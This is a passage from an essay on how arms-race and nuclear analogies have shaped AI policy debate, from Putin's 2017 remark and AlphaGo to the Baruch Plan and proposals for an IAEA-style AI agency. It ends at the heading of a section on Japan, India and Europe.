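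In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to none. That July China's State Council published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Vladimir Putin's best-known remark about AI followed on 1 September, in a talk to schoolchildren. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), organisers expected more than a million pupils to watch online. Putin opened by describing fierce competition between countries, though he said he meant competitors, not enemies. He said AI brings colossal opportunities, but also threats that are hard to predict. He then said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler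 of the world" (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017).

The Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) reports that Putin also told the pupils it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly. According to GantNews, he promised that if Russia led in AI, it would share the technology with the world as it shares nuclear technology. WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* began with his line about ruling the world, which it called a tip on "planetary domination". Within days, Musk wrote that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. In May 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. However, Russia was not a leading country in AI, so his remark is poor evidence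 of what the leading countries were doing.

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, who had led the third offset at the Pentagon, was his deputy. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It proposed doubling civilian research spending on AI every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

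The commission also opposed the worldwide ban on autonomous weapons that the 2015 letter had called for, because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. The letter's signatories and the commission agreed that if one great power armed itself with AI, the others would follow. They supported opposite policies because they disagreed about whether rivals would comply with a ban, a question that the arms race analogy can't answer.

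### AlphaGo as Sputnik

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the shock had led the United States to found NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and to spend heavily on science teaching. In Lee's account, AlphaGo had a similar effect on China. By his count, more than 280 million people there watched the match against Lee Sedol, and the State Council published its AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie lost.

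This analogy puts China in the place of the United States, and a London company owned by Google in the place of the Soviet Union. It fits the shock well, since foreigners had won at a game the Chinese had played for more than two thousand years. But Sputnik also frightened Americans because its rocket could have carried a nuclear warhead to their cities, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go.

China's national AI plan of July 2017 probably didn't begin with AlphaGo's three games that May. Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, and that October the White House published a research strategy, which gave Beijing another government to measure itself against. AlphaGo may have contributed to the Chinese documents, the first of which appeared two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, but the timing doesn't prove that it caused the plan.

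Lee was well placed to observe China's response, but he also invested in Chinese AI companies, so he had an interest in describing the country as newly committed to AI. In the same book, he says the AI boom has more in common with electricity and the Industrial Revolution than with the Cold War, and he was not calling for an arms race. American readers could easily adopt the phrase "Sputnik moment" without that qualification, because it suggested that China was now racing the United States.

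People draw a milder policy from Sputnik than from Munich, because it involves laboratories and schools instead of war. Americans can also find the comparison flattering as well as critical, since they remember that they caught up and landed on the Moon. A speaker who wants public money therefore has good reason to announce a Sputnik moment whether or not the rival is ahead. In 2025, Americans applied the phrase to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

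### Counting the race talk

*Mainframes*, a 2020 study by Andrew Imbrie and others at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), checked whether talk of an AI arms race was as widespread as headlines suggest. It searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for what it called the competition frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted.

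Writers used the frame in more articles over time, but its share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They mostly used it to explain the state of the world, though a growing share used it to call for change or criticised the frame itself. In the United States, those who most often used it to call for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, they were most often connected with the French and Russian governments.

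A follow-up study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), covered 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It compared the competition frame with frames about killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. The competition frame appeared 1,702 times, far more often than any of the others. Yet in 2020 it appeared in only 1.3 per cent of the articles on AI, and more than 95 per cent of articles used none of the four frames. Many were plain financial reporting.

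Even 1.3 per cent overstates arms-race talk, because the search also counted rivalry between companies. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, used the competition frame more than any other source, and articles using that frame mentioned Google more than any other organisation. But the search matched only set terms within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it will have missed writers who described a race in other words. A count of articles also can't show which ones influenced officials.

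In the peak year of 2015, the killer-robots frame was almost as common as the competition frame, which Imbrie and colleagues connect with the publicity work of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The open letter of that July combined the two ideas. People who wanted to prevent an AI arms race may have done much to make the phrase familiar.

### What an arms race requires

An arms race requires rivals, weapons and a build-up in which each side responds to the other. Before 1914 Britain and Germany raced to build battleships, and each could count the ships in the other's shipyards. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson later described such races with a pair of equations, in which a country arms faster when its rival has more weapons and more slowly when its own existing weapons cost more. Much of the spending on AI isn't part of an arms race, because it would have risen anyway. Google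 and Tencent would want better AI for their customers even if their governments were on good terms.

Most scholars who have examined the label object to it for a different reason: AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, reports broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race for this reason, citing Matthijs Maas. Heather Roff made a similar case in 2019 in an article subtitled "The AI 'Arms Race' Isn't One".

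A country is less safe when a rival builds another warhead, but not when the rival improves its software for diagnosing cancer, which may even help the country's own patients. The argument that a country must match a rival's spending therefore holds for some uses of AI but not others. CSET complains that talk of an arms race obscures which applications deserve priority.

Hatz notes that those who reject the arms-race label for AI in general mostly accept that states can race over its military uses, citing Maas, Edward Geist and Paul Scharre. Drones, cyberweapons and systems that find targets are arms in the ordinary sense. Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was still too small a part of defence budgets to count as an arms race. He thought the danger was that armed forces, afraid of falling behind, would field systems before testing them properly.

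Because AI is general-purpose, the same chips and programs can serve a hospital or an army. A government therefore can't easily tell whether a rival's civilian progress is harmless, and a cautious one may treat all of it as military. The problem persists in the debate about artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people at most intellectual work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes the argument that traditional arms control is poorly suited to this kind of AI, and one of its proposals is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

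### Talking a race into being

The "arms race" label could also become true because people believe it. If a government thinks it is in a race, it spends more and shares less, and its rivals see this and respond. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) therefore examined the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They warn that racing could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They identify a mechanism but don't measure how strong it is.

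A Sputnik moment can start an arms race through an honest mistake about the rival, as happened after Sputnik itself. Many American politicians became convinced that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States went on to build about a thousand, and the Soviet Union later built a large force of its own.

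Americans showed some sign of making a similar mistake about AI. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports part of a survey of 2,000 Americans that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe conducted in 2018. They asked each respondent to compare AI research in either the United States or China with that of other industrialised countries. Of those asked about China, 45 per cent called its research above average and another 7 per cent called it the best in the world. Of those asked about the United States, the figures were 36 and 10 per cent. Zhang and Dafoe cite an estimate by the researcher Jeffrey Ding that China's AI capability was then about half of America's.

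The gap in opinion was small, and about a quarter of respondents said they did not know. Still, it could be dangerous if officials also overestimated a rival. The working paper *Information Hazards in AI Races* reports that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which makes a disaster more likely than in a race where both states know the truth.

### Why safer technology can be more dangerous

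Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that more work on safety, the seemingly obvious remedy for corner-cutting, can backfire. Their mathematical model is a game between two states, each with a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and a chance of moving up a level in each period. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

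The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and a disaster gives both states −1. Stafford and colleagues call *e* the enmity between the states. It lies between 0 and 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster, but the higher the enmity, the more risk a state will take to avoid losing.

Suppose researchers make the most powerful version safer. Each deployment becomes less dangerous, but states that had been waiting have less reason to wait, and the second effect can outweigh the first. In an invented example, the chance of disaster per deployment is 20 per cent and the chance of early deployment is 40 per cent, so the total risk is 0.20 × 0.40, or 8 per cent. If safety work cuts the chance of disaster per deployment to 12 per cent but doubles the chance of early deployment to 80 per cent, the total risk rises to 0.12 × 0.80, or 9.6 per cent. With early deployment at 80 per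 cent, the work lowers the total risk only if it brings the chance of disaster per deployment below 10 per cent.

In the model the change in behaviour comes in jumps. Stafford and colleagues work through a case in which enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead:

| Risk of disaster from the most powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both deploy their most powerful version |
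| About 17% to 20% | The state behind waits; the leader deploys a weaker version |
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if the state behind catches up |

A small safety improvement that moves the risk from just above a threshold to just below it therefore increases the total danger. The danger is lowest when the technology is either very safe or so dangerous that states avoid its most powerful version.

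Safety research can still reduce the risk. Once both states are deploying their most powerful versions, they can't become any more reckless, so every further safety improvement makes disaster less likely. They reach that point sooner when enmity is high, so safety improvements backfire mainly when rivals are still holding back. A large enough improvement also makes up for the extra deployments.

In this model, greater enmity never reduces the risk and often increases it. The model doesn't include speeches, but it suggests one way they could do harm. If leaders come to believe that the winner will be "the ruler of the world", losing looks almost as bad as a disaster, and they will accept more danger to avoid losing, even though the technology hasn't changed.

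*Safety Not Guaranteed* also complicates the common American advice to stay ahead. A clear lead is safer than a close race when enmity is only moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, because that state holds back. But when enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it will gamble on a dangerous version of the technology to make up the difference, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

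Stafford and colleagues chose the values in their model to illustrate the effect, so the results show that safety work can raise the total risk but not how often it does. The model's states also deploy only to beat each other, a simpler motive than in the paper's own historical example. According to the paper's introduction, physicists on the American bomb project worried from 1942 until the first test, in July 1945, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the decision to build the bomb came partly from fear that Germany would build one. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, however, so fear of a German bomb better explains why the project began than why it continued.

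### A survey in which everyone read of an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe's survey included an experiment on whether arguments about the race change what people want their government to do. Every respondent first read that, according to leading analysts, "an AI arms race is beginning", in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. The control group then answered the questions, while each of the other groups read one of three short news articles before answering.

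| Article | Argument | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

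Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of the race, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

On average, respondents agreed weakly with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so a person's view on one barely predicted their view on the other. GovAI reports that many respondents did not see the two policies as alternatives, though commentators often present them that way. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives the correlation for each group. The strongest was still weak, at −0.12, among those who had read the article with Musk's warning.

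The article with Musk's warning was also the only one that clearly changed opinion. It lowered agreement with the statement about military investment "by 27%", but it is unclear what the figure measures. It could mean 27 percentage points, 27 per cent of the control group's average or 0.27 of a point on the answer scale. A fall of 27 percentage points after one short article would be nearly four times the effect that Blair and colleagues found for a president's historical comparison, so one of the two smaller readings is more likely.

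Oddly, the article quoting Hawking gave the same warning about war but had no clear effect. Readers may have trusted Musk more, or the appeal to common humanity may have distracted them from the danger. With three articles and two statements, there were six effects to estimate, so one could also stand out by chance. The nationalist article may have failed because the introduction had already told everyone that China was spending billions.

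That introduction is the experiment's main limitation as evidence about the analogy. The control group also read that an arms race was beginning, and both policy statements repeat the phrase, so the experiment can compare arguments about an arms race but can't measure the effect of calling the competition one. To measure that effect, researchers would have to describe the same American and Chinese spending to some respondents as an arms race and to others with a neutral word such as "competition", and word the policy questions neutrally for both groups. Surveying people outside the United States would also help. Zhang and Dafoe planned to survey Chinese respondents next.

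## 2023–2024: nuclear weapons as the model for AI institutions

The race comparisons of the 2010s concerned rivalry between states. In 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, heads of AI companies began to rank the dangers of AI alongside those of nuclear war. Some asked for an international body to control the technology. They usually cited as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons.

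### Two months in 2023

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They expected that "something like an IAEA" would eventually have to oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Tracking computing power and energy use would help make this workable. Companies could begin following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them by law.

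The post proposes exempting models below the threshold from licences and audits, and it describes the risks of the systems then on sale as similar to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict control of a technology that did not yet exist and light regulation of the products it sold. The company gave up little by making this argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

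On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the prevention of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported more than 300 signatories that day. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and two of the field's most cited scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but nobody from Meta's leadership. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as making such concerns easier to voice.

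The sentence ranks three risks together in importance without claiming that they arise in the same way or have the same remedy, so it is not strictly an analogy. The historical comparison came in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which referred to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said there that people now needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists had held before the bomb existed. He added that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

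On 12 June, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the claim stronger by saying that experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023). The signatories had asked for a similar priority, which they could have done while thinking the risk smaller or less certain. At the same event, Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) adds his caveat that only member states could create one.

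Five weeks later he addressed the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. These bodies do very different work. The aviation body sets technical standards, while the climate panel assesses research and carries out no inspections. Guterres was the most prominent official supporter of the IAEA model, but his remarks also included several of the main objections to it. He told the Council that the public already had access to powerful models, that AI tools could cross borders almost without trace, unlike nuclear material, and that private companies led the field.

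In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched an advisory body on AI at the press conference recorded in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. The body's final report, in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. It left a stronger institution with verification powers for later, in case the risks grew. The General Assembly established the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The UN's new AI institutions so far therefore resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change much more than the IAEA.

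### Secrecy before Hiroshima

Researchers had already studied the conversations that Hendrycks had in mind. Hatz summarises several of their works, beginning with Katja Grace's 2015 study of the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd. Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared that Germany would use it first. After German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, he pressed physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on fission, but a group in Paris published anyway. Grace concludes that he had at best limited or ambiguous success, though he probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists think harder about the uses of their work.

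Two episodes show why the effect of withholding research is hard to judge. In 1940 Szilárd persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, whose own measurement was faulty, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

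Toby Ord drew a firmer lesson in 2022 from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Soviet spies obtained its secrets despite the security at Los Alamos, its main laboratory. Ord uses this to argue against leaving most safety work until just before developers have powerful AI. He thinks the key ideas would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind and a leading team would have little time to stop and make its system safe.

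The analogy holds even though a stolen AI model would be easier to use than a stolen bomb design. If anything, this difference strengthens Ord's conclusion. The Soviet Union stole a bomb design but still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and it did not test a weapon until 1949, four years after the Americans. A thief who copied a finished AI model would need only enough computers to run it.

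In 2021, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. Their main case was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control.

### The Baruch Plan in Washington and Moscow

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 for an early approach to the Soviet Union, and Churchill distrusted him for it. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, produced a detailed scheme. They doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear plants, since the same plant could serve a power station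 or a bomb. They therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. Building such a plant would then be enough to show that a country was breaking the rules.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch made it harsher by adding punishment for violators and barring permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect them. He presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs only when the control system was working.

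In Washington, this looked generous because the only country with the bomb was offering to give it up. Truman thought of Americans as "trustees of this new force" (quoted in Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*), and offering to share control went beyond a trustee's duty. Keeping the bombs until the end seemed prudent, because if the United States destroyed its weapons first, it would have no protection if Stalin cheated.

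Soviet leaders saw the order of the stages quite differently. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to foreign surveyors and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had weapons. Even after the last stage, the Americans would know how to make a bomb and the Soviets would not. The authority would also belong to a UN in which America's friends had most of the votes, so without a veto the Soviet Union might be outvoted and punished.

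Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss controls, and the veto would remain. On 1 July the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which, as Vermeer notes, forbade exchanging information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy. Both events made the American offer look less generous. The commission approved the plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent.

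According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. They infer that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will never look fair to its rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe add other causes, including the growing Cold War, American domestic politics and too much secrecy. This evidence comes from the diplomatic record, so it covers how governments expected the plan to affect them, not how the public in either country saw it.

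Stalin may have been unwilling to accept any plan, however fair. He had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, soon after Hiroshima, and we can't know whether a better offer in 1946 would have changed his mind. The problem of who goes first is a more secure lesson, because it doesn't depend on Stalin's intentions or on the physics of the bomb. OpenAI's post suggests, for example, that developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. Those behind would stay behind if the limit applied equally to everyone, but if it applied only to the leader, the others could catch up, and the leader would have the same reason to refuse that Truman had for keeping his bombs.

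### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed 43 articles, preprints and policy reports that draw explicitly on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, which she found by searching academic databases and the web. She left out works that don't engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations. Those rules suit a review of lessons learned, but they will have excluded many critics who simply reject the comparison. She also searched only for work in English, so the review can't show which lessons Chinese, Russian or Japanese researchers draw.

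The works fall into four problem areas:

- **The early development of a powerful technology.** This includes the studies of Szilárd, the Manhattan Project and the Baruch Plan.
- **International security.** Researchers adapt ideas about deterrence and arms races, or propose controlling the supply of advanced chips as states control bomb material.
- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the favourite model here, among others such as CERN, the European physics laboratory.
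- **Safety regulation within one country.** Researchers look to the rules for nuclear power stations, often alongside those for aviation or medicines.

The work on domestic regulation is the most optimistic. One proposal would require AI developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below a preset limit, as nuclear plant operators must. Another draws on nuclear liability law, which directs damage claims to the operator, often caps them, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Lawmakers can adopt such rules without a rival power's consent, which probably explains some of the optimism.

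Critics often dismiss the nuclear analogy because AI and nuclear technology are so different. Hatz replies that much of the analogy's value doesn't depend on close similarity. It gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing how the two cases differ, as well as warnings about what will not work. It also widens the range of options that people are willing to discuss. For example, because Acheson and Lilienthal proposed an international monopoly of dangerous nuclear plants, a similar proposal for AI is at least not absurd.

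Hatz is most convincing about concepts and options, because a concept can be useful even when it fits badly, and people can consider a radical plan without believing it will succeed. Her argument about warnings combines two different kinds. If the IAEA's methods can't work on software, the difference between uranium and software is itself the lesson, as she argues. But the failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if its causes are also present with AI, so that kind of warning depends on similarity as much as a recommendation does.

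### An IAEA for AI, piece by piece

The IAEA's inspectors count and weigh nuclear material, compare the results with the operator's records, and use seals, cameras and samples to detect tampering. They plan their work around the amount needed for a bomb, which the agency puts at about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council but has no power to punish it. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

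The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civil sites to open. OpenAI's proposed agency would instead inspect only the most advanced projects, which in nuclear terms would include the American and Russian weapons laboratories. The proposal is closer to what Acheson and Lilienthal wanted than to the IAEA, which the great powers accepted partly because it did not subject them to such inspections.

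Most proposals treat advanced computer chips as the counterpart of nuclear material. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) is otherwise critical of the nuclear analogy but accepts that both a bomb and a large AI model require physical inputs that few can obtain. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML.

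In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn argue that chips cannot play the role of uranium. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China and expect Chinese companies to learn to make their own. Better algorithms can also raise performance without better chips. But they overstate the contrast when they say that nuclear technology depends on geographically concentrated raw materials. Uranium ore is fairly common. Enriching it is the difficult step, and other countries can learn or steal that industrial skill, much as they can with chipmaking.

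Controls can still be useful when some countries get around them. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave them up, although several of the others got around the controls.

Two other differences weaken the comparison with uranium more. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and would eventually be inspecting fairly ordinary computers. Also, once someone has trained a model, anyone with the file can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work on controlling computing power Hatz reviews, acknowledge the copying problem and add that chips are harder to detect because they aren't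 radioactive. They therefore borrow only the general logic of controlling inputs, which could slow the training of new models but not recall one already in circulation.

Nuclear inspection is a poor analogy for evaluating AI models. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors used a device that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Both sides could check that measurement. No comparable instrument can tell a harmless AI model from a dangerous one. Evaluators can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but if it doesn't do so in their tests, they may not have found the right way to prompt it.

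Inspectors could measure where the chips are and how much electricity a data centre uses. Mauricio Baker, in a study that Hatz cites, argues that focusing inspections on hardware might reduce the difficulties of verification to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. Such inspections would be a sound counterpart to counting uranium. But an inspector who knows that a company has trained a very large model still doesn't know whether it designs medicines or poisons. As Klyman and Piliero point out, one system might do both, whereas a nuclear power station can run without making bomb-grade material.

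The IAEA's members are states, while most AI developers are companies. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. This difference is legally manageable. Private firms also run nuclear power stations, under licence from governments that answer to the IAEA, and the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. The political difficulty is greater, because a government that signs an AI treaty must restrain some of its richest companies, whose experts it also relies on for advice.

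Finally, AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Vermeer argues that the bombings, the later tests of more powerful weapons and the accident at Chernobyl gave the public a lasting fear of nuclear technology that AI may never inspire. He adds that descriptions of an AI catastrophe are less detailed than those of a nuclear war. The response to Hiroshima was not unified, though several authors in Hatz's review say it was and contrast it with today's disagreement about AI. The bombings made people want nuclear technology controlled, but governments did not agree on how. The Baruch Plan failed the following year, the IAEA did not exist until 1957, and the NPT dates from 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty succeeded because both superpowers by then had large arsenals aimed at each other and a common interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

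### Other models, and the argument up to 2026

Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, did not choose between accepting and rejecting the nuclear model. He compared nuclear technology with three others whose rules people had proposed copying for AI:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
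| Both civil and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "no" for the military use of genetic engineering refers to the policies of the 1970s, when scientists voluntarily paused some DNA experiments until they agreed on safeguards at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. Controls on encryption ended badly because the U.S. government tried to stop the spread of software and set national security against the interests of American industry.

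Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on what AI turns out to be. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, a body like the IAEA might suit it. If its risks are small, the loose arrangements of the internet would be enough. If it is dangerous but cheap, he prefers the example of genetic engineering and warns against that of encryption. These conditions can overlap. The most advanced models are expensive to train, yet Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models just one generation behind were free to download. An agency that inspected only the largest projects could therefore miss much of the danger.

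Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what states do with AI than what they possess. Their precedents include a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on dangerous manoeuvres at sea and a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal business secrets by hacking. The naval agreement has lasted, but American officials later accused China of breaking the pledge, so rules of behaviour have enforcement problems too. Klyman and Piliero also recommend that rivals share safety technology for AI, as the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authority. Jeffrey Ding's research on such exchanges, which Hatz reviews, suggests that more complex technologies require more trust between the two sides, because sharing them can expose sensitive information.

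The IAEA remained a popular model among company heads. Horowitz and Kahn begin their 2025 article with an interview with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Asked whether he feared ending up like Oppenheimer, Hassabis called for an international institution and gave the IAEA as an example. Horowitz and Kahn regard the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They also argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, as with engines or electricity. They prefer bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, and think time spent on an "IAEA for AI" takes away from more practical work.

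Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could be different if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. OpenAI's proposal was specifically about superintelligence. Much of the dispute is therefore about what AI will become rather than about nuclear history, and studying that history can't settle it. People who expect a system that leaves all rivals permanently behind have reason to study how governments handled the bomb, while aviation is a better guide for those who expect many useful programs of varying quality.

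Defenders of the analogy also answer that critics look at too small a part of nuclear history. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points to the moral stigma around nuclear weapons, the experts who helped design safeguards, and a Cold War method called graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a small concession, announces it and waits for the other to match it. The usual example is Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963; a treaty banning them followed two months later. This method partly solves the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, since neither side has to take a large risk first. It works less well when a single small step might be decisive, as believers in superintelligence fear.

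Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, still chose nuclear arms control as their main reference in 2026. They argue that it dealt with dangers on a comparable scale and offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on measures they could verify. The length of that record is a good reason to study it, but the claim about scale rests on an assumption that critics dispute. They also say that the analogy is an efficient way to explain the issues because AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. That makes it useful for teaching, but Jervis's work on how people learn from history suggests caution, since the case that comes most easily to mind is not necessarily the one that fits.

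Their paper limits the comparison to military AI, where it is strongest, and even there they do not call for an immediate treaty. They write that it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out their own policies and cannot reliably verify compliance. For now, they favour confidence-building measures like those of the Cold War, in which rivals reduce risk through openness without agreeing to limits. The treaties they admire are also in decline. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

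## Readings in Japan, India and Europe since 2023

Japan and India have their own reasons to view the nuclear comparison differently from the United States. Japan is the only country to have suffered an atomic attack, and India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Europe, governments and the Vatican have often compared AI instead with wartime codebreaking, post-war physics, the aircraft industry and nineteenth-century factories. Most of the evidence is official text and commentary. One survey of the public in France, India, Japan and the United States covered AI weapons, but its questions were about fiction.

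### Hiroshima as the name of a process

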